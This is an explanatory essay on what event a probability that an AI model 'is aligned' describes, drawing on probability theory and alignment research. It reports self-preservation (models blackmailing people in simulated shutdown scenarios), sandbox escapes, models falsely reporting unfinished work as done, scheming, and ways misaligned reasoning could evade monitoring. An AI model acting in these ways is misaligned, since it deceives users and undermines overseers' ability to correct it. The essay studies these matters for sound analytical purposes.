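# What event an AI alignment probability is a probability of

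## What must be fixed before alignment can have a probability

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, or in keeping with human values. The word also refers to the result, so a model "is aligned" if the effort worked. Researchers and companies now attach probabilities to that result, usually after observing a model's behavior in tests. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, put about 90% on the claim that current AIs try to strike a reasonable balance between what their developers and their users intend, on the vast majority of inputs they receive in practice.

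An alignment probability resembles a weather forecast, but it is much less clear what anyone would check to find out whether the event happened. If a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday, anyone can check on Wednesday whether it rained.

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a language model, M, 1,000 test tasks, and M fails none of them. Failing means acting against the standard the testers chose. The tasks are a behavioural test, meaning a finite set of situations in which a model is judged only by what it says and does. M is about to start on 10,000 real tasks when someone who has seen the test results says it is "95% likely to be aligned". Nobody knows anything else about M.

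Suppose the 10,000 tasks are over and we can inspect every record of them. What in those records would show whether M was aligned?

### Events and outcomes

Probability theory assigns numbers to events, which are sets of possible outcomes. For one roll of a die, the outcome space is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, the set of everything that could happen. "The die lands even" is the event {2, 4, 6}, and for a fair die its probability is 3/6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example "odd or less than 4", which is {1, 2, 3, 5} and has probability 4/6. Both phrases name events because each is definitely true or false whichever face comes up.

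"The die lands high" names an event only once "high" is defined, and rolling the die cannot show which definition the speaker meant. If high means four or more, the probability is 1/2, and if it means five or more, the probability is 1/3.

Philosophers have paid more attention to what probability is than to what has probabilities, according to the same entry. With alignment, the first difficulty is saying what has the probability. Two people can agree completely about the nature of probability and still not know what "M is aligned" refers to.

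One possible outcome space for M is the number of real tasks it fails, from 0 to 10,000. The event "M fails no task" then contains one outcome, and "M fails at most ten tasks" contains eleven. But "M is scheming" is not an event in this space. Scheming means behaving well to gain trust or avoid correction while pursuing a different goal, so a scheming model and a sincere one could both have zero failures, which is a single outcome in this space. Assigning a probability to scheming requires a space whose outcomes also specify what goal M is pursuing, and so assumes there is a fact about that.

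### The blanks in "the model is aligned"

At least five things are missing from the sentence, and the first is what "the model" refers to. It could be the trained weights (the numbers that training produced), those weights together with a set of instructions and tools, or a single conversation. The difference already matters for commercial products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos, and on certain topics a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers questions put to Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the later 5.2 versions: when Fable blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers if the subject is cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers if it is biology. "Fable 5.2 is aligned" might therefore be a claim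 about one set of weights or about a product that uses three.

We must also specify whose values count. Suppose a customer wants M to leave an embarrassing figure out of a summary, but the developer's rules forbid misleading omissions. M fails by someone's standard whether it omits the figure or includes it. RohanS's claim explicitly covers both developers and users and requires a reasonable balance between them, although people could still disagree about what is reasonable.

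The situations matter just as much. Anthropic put the model behind Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and most of the scenarios had no solution except escape. Help Net Security gives the result: Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. That is a failure rate, the share of situations from a stated set in which a model acts against the chosen standard. Nobody should expect the same 3.1% on ordinary office work, where a task rarely requires breaking out of anything. (Choosing the set to count over is a version of what philosophers call the reference class problem.)

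Even once the situations are settled, someone has to decide how well a model must behave in them to count as aligned. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering matters such as honesty, manipulation and acceptance of human correction. An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and a 4, "handles well with minor imperfections", counted as a pass. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passed 90.0% of the scenarios. The benchmark sets no pass mark for a model as a whole, so readers have to choose one to decide whether that makes the model aligned. The pass mark for responses was also a choice. When people rated a sample of the same conversations, they disagreed most about the borderline cases, which fall just below that mark.

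Other writers compare models with humans, and the result depends on which human quality they choose. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned". evhub also thought the choice between what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want after ideal reflection was close, but leaned towards Claude. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws on daily work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, is harsher. It argues that a human colleague who oversold work and hid problems as often as these models did would seem pathologically dishonest. The two remarks do not strictly conflict, because they concern different models. They also apply different tests, since a single model could match a median person's ideals on reflection without matching a decent colleague's conduct at work, or the reverse.

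The last thing to fix is the period the claim covers. A claim about M could cover its next task, all 10,000 tasks, or every use anyone ever makes of the weights. The length of a single run also matters. Redwood Research describes Opus 4.6 stopping early and presenting unfinished work as finished, typically after roughly 500,000 to 700,000 tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). Someone whose sessions all end well before that point might never see this behavior.

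### Two statements about one model

Here are two ways to fill the blanks for Model M:

- M, running with this customer's instructions and tools, will go against the customer's instructions in no more than 1% of the 10,000 tasks.
- M's weights, under any instructions and with any user, will never produce a false report that a job is finished.

Suppose M goes through the 10,000 tasks and its only mistakes are in twelve very long jobs, where it reports skipped work as done. That is a failure rate of 0.12%, so the statement about the customer's instructions is true, but the statement about false reports is false. Either statement is a reasonable meaning of "M is aligned", and after the same 1,000 tests a person could rationally have given the first a probability of 95% and the second 5%.

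Something similar has happened with a real model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's system card, the document that describes the model's testing, called it "broadly well-aligned" with low rates of undesirable behaviour. A Redwood Research essay called it "pretty misaligned". Part of the gap clearly arises because the two judgements cover different situations. Redwood's judgement concerns hard, long, autonomous tasks whose results are difficult to check, and the essay expects far fewer problems in ordinary, closely supervised programming. The essay also limits its criticism to behaviour and does not allege coherent hidden goals. It attributes some of the gap to Anthropic fitting its models too closely to its own measurements, and leaves a further part unexplained, with commercial incentives as one possible cause. If that is right, some disagreement would remain even after both sides had agreed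 on the situations.

How well a model behaves and how much harm it is likely to do are separate quantities, so one person can consistently expect good behaviour and still see a serious risk. RohanS put about 90% on good behaviour across the vast majority of inputs, but also believed that misalignment would carry a more than 10% risk of existential catastrophe even if AIs always met that description, because of what they might do on the tiny minority of other inputs. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic made a similar pair of claims about Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered it the best-aligned model it had released, on essentially every dimension it could measure, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

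### Credence, chance and evidence

The "95%" is also ambiguous, because it could be a credence or a chance. A credence is how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A chance is a probability that exists in the world regardless of what anyone believes.

Suppose a drawer holds ten dice. Nine are fair, and one is loaded so that it lands six half the time. Someone draws a die without looking closely and is about to roll it. The chance of a six is either 1/6 or 1/2, depending on the die. The person's credence in a six should be 0.2, which is nine tenths of 1/6 plus one tenth of 1/2. This number describes the person's information, since no die in the drawer has a 0.2 chance of landing six.

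The philosopher David Lewis connected chance and credence with his Principal Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version: given that the chance of something is x, a rational person's starting credence in it is x. The exception is someone with information about the outcome beyond its chance, such as a person who has already seen how the coin landed.

M has chances in this sense because language models usually sample their outputs at random, so the same task can go well on one attempt and badly on another. "95%" could then be a credence that M will fail none of its real tasks, or a chance that M handles any given task properly. On the second reading, the speaker should expect about 500 failures in 10,000 tasks.

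Evidence changes credences by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in the form of odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Writing H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The odds that the die from the drawer is the loaded one start at 1 to 9. If it lands six, the ratio is 3, because a six has probability 1/2 from the loaded die and 1/6 from a fair one. The odds become 3 to 9, a credence of 25%. A second six triples them again, to 9 to 9, or 50%. If all ten dice are red, seeing that this one is red has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

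The rule requires a hypothesis definite enough to make the evidence more or less probable. "The die is loaded" would be useless if nobody had said what "loaded" meant. Nobody can work out how probable 1,000 clean test results are "if M is aligned" until someone fills in the blanks.

### Ignorance and vagueness

Someone can be unsure whether M is aligned because of ignorance or because of vagueness. In a case of ignorance, the event is clear, but the person does not know whether it holds. For example, they may not know whether M will break the customer's instructions in more than 1% of its tasks, but they can find out by counting once the tasks are done. In a case of vagueness, nothing determines the answer, so further investigation does not help.

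The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates the difference with a boy who may or may not be obese. People can't tell by looking, so his mother calculates his body mass index, and when that doesn't settle it, she checks a chart of weight for height. The question is incomplete if no possible method could answer it; otherwise, only the methods tried so far are inadequate. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, makes the point with baldness, since neither the concept nor the way people use the word fixes an exact number of hairs that separates bald people from everyone else.

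Most of what "M is aligned" leaves unspecified seems to be ambiguity, a milder problem that speakers can fix by saying what they meant, such as the weights or the customer's values. "Good enough" is harder to settle because ordinary usage probably contains no exact failure rate at which a model stops being aligned. Defining "aligned" as failing at most 1% of the time gives the word a sharper meaning, much as a law does when it defines a child as anyone under eighteen. Such a definition is often worth making. It should be judged by whether it is simple, useful and close to the ordinary meaning, since there was no exact line for it to match.

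Philosophers disagree about whether vagueness is separate from ignorance. Epistemicists hold that a child becomes an adult on a particular day, and that nobody can know which day it is. On their view, a person can spread ordinary credence over the possible days, and could do the same over the possible lines between aligned and not aligned. Stephen Schiffer thinks that borderline cases call for a different attitude, "vague partial belief", which does not follow the usual arithmetic. If Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, Schiffer thinks we should be as confident that he is both as that he is either one alone. Ordinary probability would normally make the combination less likely. If 95% expressed Schiffer's attitude, it could not go into Bayes' rule as it stands. The epistemicist's 95% could, but no count of M's failures would show where the hidden line was. A speaker who wants the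 number checked therefore has to state a threshold anyway, the degree of alignment at or above which M counts as aligned.

People who use the word differ over how to turn the sentence into something that can carry a number, and there are four main views:

- On the binary reading, alignment is a property that M has or lacks, so the 95% is a credence about a fact that may be hidden.
- On the graded reading, alignment comes in degrees, such as a failure rate or a score, and the 95% is either the degree itself or a credence that the degree reaches some threshold.
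- On the context-relative reading, M is aligned only in a kind of situation and with respect to certain people or values, so the 95% means nothing until someone names them.
- On the no-event view, "M is aligned" does not describe anything that could have a probability, and the number should go to particular harms instead.

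## Alignment as a yes-or-no fact about a model

The binary reading is most convincing when the fact in question could stay hidden behind a perfect test score.

A sincere M and a scheming M could both pass all 1,000 test tasks. It would be strange to call the scheming M slightly less aligned, and even stranger to call the two equally aligned because their scores match.

### Why scheming looks like a sharp line

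*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines schemers more narrowly, as models that aim to perform well in training to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Such a model has to understand that it is in training and know what the training rewards. It also has to care about outcomes after the period over which training rewards it, and believe that scoring well now will help it get the power to pursue those outcomes.

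Many misaligned models don't meet this definition. Carlsmith explains the difference with three engineers at a widget company who could all build identical widgets. One wants to build good widgets, another simply enjoys getting good performance reviews, and the third wants good reviews because they lead to a raise and a nicer house. A schemer is like the third engineer, except that it wants power instead of a house.

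The harm a schemer does may not shrink smoothly as its test score improves. Suppose a careless model fails one task in 1,000 at random. It should fail about ten of M's 10,000 real tasks, and most of those failures will be minor errors, such as a wrong date in a summary. A schemer might do 9,999 tasks perfectly and use the remaining one to put a security hole in the customer's software. Its failure rate is a tenth of the careless model's, but most customers would much prefer the careless model.

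A better score can even be a bad sign. Training away every fault a developer catches probably improves a careless model, but Carlsmith warns that it can also teach a model with hidden goals to be more cautious about revealing them.

Scheming still doesn't perfectly predict harm. Carlsmith points out that sabotage usually lowers a schemer's reward, so it could show up in the scores. A schemer might also behave well for a very long time to avoid getting caught.

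In November 2023, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a type of model that is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has gone through fairly standard training on long, varied, real-world tasks. Carlsmith described the figure as coming "from my gut". People often repeat it without those conditions, but it doesn't measure any model in use today, and it applies to M only if M meets them.

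### Three ways to make alignment binary

Even if we agree that no schemer is aligned, we still need to decide which other models are. Researchers have done this by looking at a model's goals, by requiring that it never misbehave, and by treating one clear failure as proof of misalignment.

Anthropic (2025) relied on a claim about goals in its pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across interactions, although the model might still do clearly misaligned things in rare, isolated contexts. The evidence included more than a dozen kinds of behavioural evaluation and hundreds of hours of human testing. In extreme simulated scenarios, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. But it nearly always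 described these actions openly, and Anthropic thought the goals behind them came largely from the scenario.

Someone who says a model is aligned could easily mean that it has no coherent dangerous goals, which is a yes-or-no claim. Anthropic didn't offer this as a definition of alignment. It described Opus 4 as lacking any coherent goals that might lead it to undermine safety work, but also as "not fully aligned with our intentions for it".

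A stricter definition is that an aligned model never acts against the standard. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives two versions. A "fully aligned" system does not misbehave on any input that the laws of physics allow, while a "practically aligned" system does not misbehave on any input it will actually receive. Full alignment therefore implies practical alignment.

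Misbehaviour counts here only if it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it mispredicted a share price has made a mistake, but its objectives weren't the problem. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who gives a bad presentation rather than one who steals from the company. Changes to the weights don't count as inputs, so a system can be aligned even if such changes would make it misbehave, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery would change that.

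*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex, defines misalignment rather than alignment. A model is "intent misaligned" if, in even one case, it outputs B when the user would prefer A, provided it is capable of both producing A and telling situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex by showing it three solved programming problems before each new one. Codex wrote worse code when the earlier solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap was larger for bigger models. The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned, because it could clearly do better and they assumed that a little extra training would let it recognise the instruction. They thought it unlikely that the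 buggy examples had merely confused it, because its training data contained plenty of bad code.

The definition dates from a time when such models mostly continued whatever text came before, and according to a footnote, it has "various problems and subtleties". Under this definition, a counterexample shows that a model is misaligned, but failing to find one doesn't show that the model is aligned.

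Suppose M fails exactly one task in a million. In every failure, M says it has checked the totals on an unusually formatted invoice when it hasn't. M is able to check them and can tell that the customer wants it to, but it skips the check because training left it caring a little too much about making its work look finished. The table compares this model with a schemer that never gets an opportunity to act.

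| Definition | M, with its one failure in a million | A schemer with no opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent dangerous goals | Aligned | Not aligned |
| Never misbehaves on any possible input | Not aligned | Not aligned |
| Never misbehaves on the inputs it receives | Aligned if no such invoice arrives | Aligned if it never acts on its goal |
| One counterexample proves misalignment | Misaligned | No verdict until someone finds a case |

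If the 10,000 real tasks are a random sample, there is about a 99% chance that they include none of these invoices. Someone who knew all this about M could therefore put the probability that it is aligned at 100%, 99% or 0%, depending on the definition, and more testing wouldn't reduce the differences between those numbers.

The schemer can count as aligned under the practical rule. Carlsmith accepts something close to this. In principle, people can keep even a schemer from any misaligned power-seeking by controlling its abilities, options and incentives well enough.

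### Software that may have no faults

Safety engineers already assign a probability to the claim that a piece of software will never fail, and they keep it separate from the software's failure rate. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor.

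The primary system contained about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was that the system fail no more than one in 1,000 times the reactor needed it. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might claim that it had no design faults. Regulators might accept that this claim was very probably true, though they wouldn't treat it as certain.

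Littlewood and Rushby call a system "perfect" if it will never fail, however long it stays in use. Only critical failures count, so a perfect shutdown system could still have a misspelt label on its control panel. They distinguish the probability that a system fails on a given demand from the probability that it is not perfect. A system that fails on one demand in 1,000 will almost certainly fail eventually, whereas a system with a one in 1,000 probability of being imperfect will most likely never fail.

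This yes-or-no claim is more useful than a second failure rate for estimating how often two protection systems will fail together. Suppose each system fails on one demand in 1,000. An engineer can't multiply the two rates and conclude that both will fail together only once in a million demands, because a situation that defeats one system is probably a hard one, and so more likely to defeat the other. A perfect system never fails, however hard the situation. Littlewood and Rushby prove that the chance of both systems failing is at most the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second is imperfect, provided both of those probabilities are known.

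Any particular program either has a fault or doesn't, so it isn't obvious what its "chance of imperfection" could be. Littlewood and Rushby suggest treating the program as a random draw from all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the same problem. The chance of imperfection is then the chance of drawing a faulty one. An assessor may not know what that chance is, and this further uncertainty is a matter of credence. Similarly, the chance that M is a schemer could mean how often training like M's produces schemers.

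The parallel shows that a probability of never failing makes sense and differs from a failure rate. It gives much weaker support to using such a probability for M. Littlewood and Rushby reserve claims of perfection for very simple systems that people have analysed extensively, perhaps with a formal proof. A language model is far more complicated than the 100,000 lines of code at Sizewell. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, also limit perfection to a specific operating environment, which makes perfection more like practical alignment than full alignment.

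### Problems with the definitions

Someone who gives M a 5% probability of scheming can conclude that it is at most 95% likely to be aligned, because it could also be misaligned without scheming. If they give that a 30% probability, their probability that M is aligned is 65%.

Carlsmith writes that ruling out schemers "leaves plenty to worry about". A model might have reward as its only goal and try to seize control of the process that awards it. Or it might learn a slightly wrong goal, such as collecting anything gold when its developer wanted gold coins. After Opus 4's release, Anthropic found that in long conversations the model could become too encouraging towards simulated users with serious delusions. Such encouragement could badly hurt a real person without any scheming by the model.

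The rule that an aligned model never misbehaves has the opposite problem, because it makes alignment almost certainly false. Language models sample their outputs, so nearly any sequence of words has some tiny probability, including a false report about an invoice. The range of physically possible inputs is also enormous. If every model's probability of being fully aligned is close to zero, that number won't help anyone choose between models. Counting near misses as aligned would make alignment a matter of degree.

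Practical alignment is easier to achieve, and Carlsmith says it is what we ultimately care about. But the same weights could then count as aligned in one office and misaligned in another that handles more unusual invoices, so alignment would no longer be a fact about the model alone.

A better option is to keep the word "never" and narrow the standard. Carlsmith does this with versions of both rules that cover only misaligned attempts to gain or keep power. "M will never try to copy its weights to an outside server during these 10,000 tasks" is a much narrower claim than "M is aligned", but it could easily be true, and a person could reasonably be very confident of it.

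A definition based on goals works only if the model has goals. Chen and colleagues thought it unclear to what extent, if any, models like Codex had "intent". Carlsmith assumes that the models he discusses pursue goals, and acknowledges that this is a substantial assumption. Anthropic found that early training versions of Opus 4 often took on personas with various goals, many of them undesirable, and that their behavior varied considerably between episodes.

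A model with no stable goals has no stable dangerous goals, but neither does a pocket calculator. Passing this test removes one serious worry without showing that the model will do what people want. (Whether models are consistent enough to have stable goals is a question for experiments.)

### Misalignment without a stated goal

A search for coherent goals could also miss something dangerous. Anthropic's case relied partly on the reasoning Opus 4 writes out while working through a problem. One evaluation gave models a harmless task along with a harmful one to carry out secretly. With extended reasoning, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic argued that a model this bad at hiding complex plans would probably have shown signs of a deceptive motive.

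METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned that step in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It argued that Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations wouldn't make obvious. Keeping quiet about a goal might be easy, even for a model that can't carry out a complicated secret plan. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour, could have taught Opus 4 not to write such things down, and could also have taught it to recognise tests without reasoning about them.

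METR was concerned partly because Anthropic first told it that training had put only negligible pressure on the written reasoning, then found on further investigation that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR was also unimpressed by two exercises in which auditors had caught misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models. The behaviours were common and easy to trigger, so catching them was weak evidence that the auditors would catch something rare or sophisticated.

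METR still mostly agreed that Opus 4 was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It based this partly on the model's limited abilities and on experience with earlier models. That is a good reason to think Opus 4 was safe enough at the time, but limited abilities don't show that a model is aligned, and the reassurance would weaken for a more capable model.

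The objection is a serious problem for any definition based on goals. Suppose M writes weaker code whenever a task would help people monitor AI models, and never gives a reason for it. If this habit counts as a goal, reading M's reasoning can't rule out dangerous goals. Otherwise, M could be dangerous without having any dangerous goals.

Anthropic has continued to use the test alongside a broader description of behaviour. Its 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 finds no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, but does find "limited context-dependent misalignment", meaning misalignment that appears only under certain conditions.

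### Betting on scheming

Scheming also has borderline cases, though defenders of the binary reading can reply that it is a clear enough event to bet on even if being "aligned" is not. A model might score well partly because it likes reward and partly because it wants power. Carlsmith asks whether such a model is enough of a schemer to be dangerous in the way schemers are. This includes whether it would hide its goals even when given a fair chance to reveal them, support a takeover long after its current task had ended, deliberately underperform, or sabotage safety work.

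Borderline cases don't matter much if they are unlikely. Suppose someone thinks M is 4% likely to be clearly a schemer, 1% likely to be a borderline case, and 95% likely to be clearly not a schemer. However we classify the borderline case, the probability of scheming is between 4% and 5%. The same person might think M is 30% likely to be clearly aligned, 10% likely to be clearly misaligned, and 60% likely to be somewhere in between. The probability that M is aligned could then be anything from 30% to 90%, depending on how we classify the cases in between.

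Settling the bet would be harder. Catching M planting security holes, and showing that it did so to gain power later, would prove that it was scheming. But good behavior might never prove that it wasn't, because a patient schemer would also behave well. Better tools for examining a model's internal workings could help. Still, a credence only requires that the question have an answer, even if no one can find it, just as people can sensibly hold views about whether a suspect who died a century ago was guilty.

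If the speaker's 95% is the probability that M is not scheming, it is a valid probability. The speaker should say "not scheming" rather than "aligned", because a customer who hears "aligned" will also expect M to check the invoices.

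## Alignment as a matter of degree

On the graded reading, "aligned" is a matter of degree, like "reliable" or "healthy", and most decisions depend on how aligned a model is. A customer who expects M to check invoices will want to know how often it skips one. Most offices could tolerate one skipped check in a million, but one in ten would make M useless.

Test results fit this view well. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave 19 current models 41 office tasks, three times each, inside a simulated company. Each task contained something that could lead a model to misbehave. In one, the system rejected an update to a patient's record, and the model could either admit this to the clinic or claim that the update had gone through. Every model committed violations, with rates ranging from 22% of runs for the best model to 55%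 for the worst. If aligned models had to never misbehave, all 19 would count as misaligned, despite the large difference in their violation rates.

The gaps can be even wider. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 35 scenarios in which an agent discovers both a threat, such as a planned shutdown, and a harmful way to respond. The models' misalignment rates differed by as much as 62 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate stayed close to zero.

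Developers also talk about alignment as a matter of degree, not as something a model either has or lacks. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its "most aligned model to date" on an automated audit of behaviour, and later called Mythos 5.1 "a slight regression".

The graded reading can also cover scheming, by giving a schemer a very low degree of alignment. But a schemer can have a very low failure rate, so the degree can't just be a failure rate, and anyone who says alignment comes in degrees has to say what the degrees measure.

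### Counting failures

The simplest scale is the failure rate. Even this scale is partly subjective, because someone has to decide what counts as one situation and what counts as a failure.

The first choice can change the number greatly. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports on AI agents that emailed one another while doing business. Every model sent at least one misaligned email in half or more of its runs, and four models did so in all of them. The rate per email can be much lower for the same behaviour. If M sent 100 emails per run, and each had an independent 1% chance of being misaligned, about 63% of its runs would contain a misaligned email.

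The second choice also affects the measured rate. After seeing their initial results, Sadon and colleagues wrote new rules for ambiguous cases, such as a message that a model sends before it learns that the system has refused a change. The new rules reclassified 33 more runs as violations and raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%, although its behavior had not changed. Graders also make mistakes. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an AI grader that flagged about twice as many cases of one kind of misconduct as it should have.

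A model can also keep its violation rate low by getting little work done. Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations in the office tasks, but it did the task correctly in only 30 of its 122 answered runs. GPT-6 Astra had almost the same violation rate and got 88 of 123 right. Whether Nova Pro's low success rate makes it less aligned depends on whether the standard for alignment includes doing the work.

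### Weighing the harm

A failure rate counts a wrong date and a security hole equally. One fix is to score the severity of each failure. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), four AI judges give each run a score from 0 to 5. Runs that score 3 or more count towards the misalignment rate, and the benchmark reports average severity separately.

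The two measures can rank models differently. For example, one model might score 3 in 10 of its 100 runs and another might score 5 in 8 of its 100 runs, with both scoring 0 in the rest. The first has the higher misalignment rate, 10% against 8%, but the second has the higher average severity, 0.4 against 0.3.

Averaging these scores assumes that one run at 5 is exactly as bad as five runs at 1, which is probably wrong for most real harms. A customer who knows what failures cost can use those costs instead:

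expected loss per task = (chance of failure 1 × its cost) + (chance of failure 2 × its cost) + ...

Take the careless model with its ten minor errors and the schemer with its one security hole. If a minor error costs $50 and the hole costs $1 million, the careless model loses the customer $500 and the schemer loses it $1 million. This scale puts them in the right order, provided that someone knows about the hole. (Adding up different kinds of misconduct also assumes that they belong on one scale. Petrova and Burden found that models which did well on one kind tended to do well on others, whereas Levine (2026), in *Measuring AI Values*, calls collapsing many values into one number "a category error".)

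### Value lost against an ideal

Expected loss measures only the harm a model does. A more complete scale would compare everything a model achieves with the best it could have achieved, as Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) do in *Value Alignment Verification*.

They imagine a robot that moves between states, meaning the situations it can be in. A reward function, R, gives each state a number for how much the human likes it. The robot's policy, π′, is its rule for choosing actions. The value of that policy from a state s is the total reward the robot can expect to collect if it starts there, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. V*(s) stands for the highest value that any policy could reach from s, and V′(s) for the value of the robot's own policy. The robot is "ε-value aligned" if

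V*(s) − V′(s) ≤ ε for every state s

In words, wherever the robot starts, its behavior leaves the human at most ε worse off than the best possible behavior would. The robot is exactly aligned when ε is 0, and any larger ε allows some imperfection.

One of their examples is a small island divided into squares. The green goal is worth +50, each white land square −1, and each blue water square −50. In a simplified case that ignores the discount on later rewards, the best route from a certain square crosses two white squares and reaches the goal, for a total of −1 − 1 + 50 = 48. One robot crosses four white squares instead and gets 46, a loss of 2. Another crosses a single water square and gets −50 + 50 = 0, a loss of 48. Neither robot is exactly aligned, but if ε is 5 and both act perfectly from every other square, the first is aligned within the tolerance and the second is not.

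The definition requires the loss to be small from every state, so a low average can't make up for a large loss from one square. Suppose the island has 100 squares, and the robot that enters the water does so from only one of them. Its average loss is 0.48, lower than the average of a robot that loses 2 from every square. But at an ε of 5, it fails the definition and the other robot passes.

A robot can also pass despite a risk of rare accidents, because value is an average over chance outcomes. If a robot takes the best route but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going through the water, it loses only 0.048 on average and passes easily.

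Under strong assumptions, a short test can establish exact alignment. On the island, two questions are enough if the robot always maximises its own reward and that reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's. The tester asks whether the robot prefers going to the goal over visiting more white squares, and whether it prefers white squares to water. Watching the robot act can't prove exact alignment, because it might choose differently the next time it reaches the same square.

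This scale would be very hard to apply to M, because nobody can write down a reward function for every office task or work out the best response to each. The size of ε also has no meaning apart from the human's units, because doubling all the rewards doubles every loss. The definition is still useful because it shows what someone has to supply to turn "perfectly aligned" into "aligned enough": an ideal, a measure of distance from it, and a tolerance.

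### Ranking models without a pass mark

Another option is to drop the ideal and compare models with one another. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, do this by having models judge each other. They start with a written list of principles, for example about kindness. Two models answer the same question, and a third decides which answer fits the principles better without knowing who wrote them. After many such comparisons, a statistical model estimates how much each judge i trusts each model j, written T(i,j). Each judge has a total trust of 1 to divide among the models. The score of model j is then

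t(j) = the sum over all judges i of t(i) × T(i,j)

Judges with high scores therefore count for more. Chang and colleagues reason that a model that behaves kindly is probably also better at recognising kindness, though they acknowledge that this may not hold for every trait. As a check, they asked people to make the same comparisons. People disagreed with the models about as much as they disagreed with each other.

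The scores of all the models add up to 1. To make them easier to read, the researchers convert them to ratings like those of chess players, where N is the number of models:

rating = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(N × t)

In a group of five, a model with a fifth of the total scores 1500. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1567 for kindness in one such group, which corresponds to about 29% of the total, and DeepSeek v3 scored 1419, or about 13%.

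These ratings could help someone choose the kindest of the five models, but they can't show whether any of them is kind enough. In a group of five cruel models, the least cruel would still score above 1500. If all five became kinder to the same extent, their ratings might not change. A model's rating can also change when other models join the comparison. When Chang and colleagues added two models to a group of four, Grok 4 fell from 1501 to 1478, even though they had adjusted the scale to keep the average of the original four fixed. The other three moved by no more than ten points.

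### From a degree to a probability

None of these scales produces a probability that a model is aligned. A degree is a quantity, like tomorrow's temperature in Paris. The temperature itself has no probability, but there is a probability that it reaches 20°C, because it either will or won't. Similarly, if D is M's degree of alignment, a probability has to be attached to a claim about D, such as "D is at least 0.9".

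The same beliefs about M can lead to very different probabilities of alignment, depending on the threshold. Suppose someone gives a 60% probability to M's failure rate being below 0.1%, 35% to its being between 0.1% and 1%, and 5% to its being higher. If "aligned" means failing less than 0.1% of the time, M is 60% likely to be aligned. If it means failing no more than 1% of the time, M is 95% likely to be aligned.

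There is a way to get a single number without a threshold. In *Probability measures of fuzzy events* (1968), Zadeh extended probability to events that can happen to a degree. *A Fundamental Probabilistic Fuzzy Logic Framework Suitable for Causal Reasoning* (2022) restates his definition, which for a list of possible cases comes to

P(aligned) = the sum over all cases x of P(x) × μ(x)

Here μ(x) is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which M counts as aligned in case x. If the degree is 1 when M never fails and falls linearly to 0 at a failure rate of 1%, then a rate of 0.1% gives a degree of 0.9 and a rate of 0.6% gives 0.4. Someone who assigns these two rates probabilities of 60% and 40% gets an expected degree of alignment of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.

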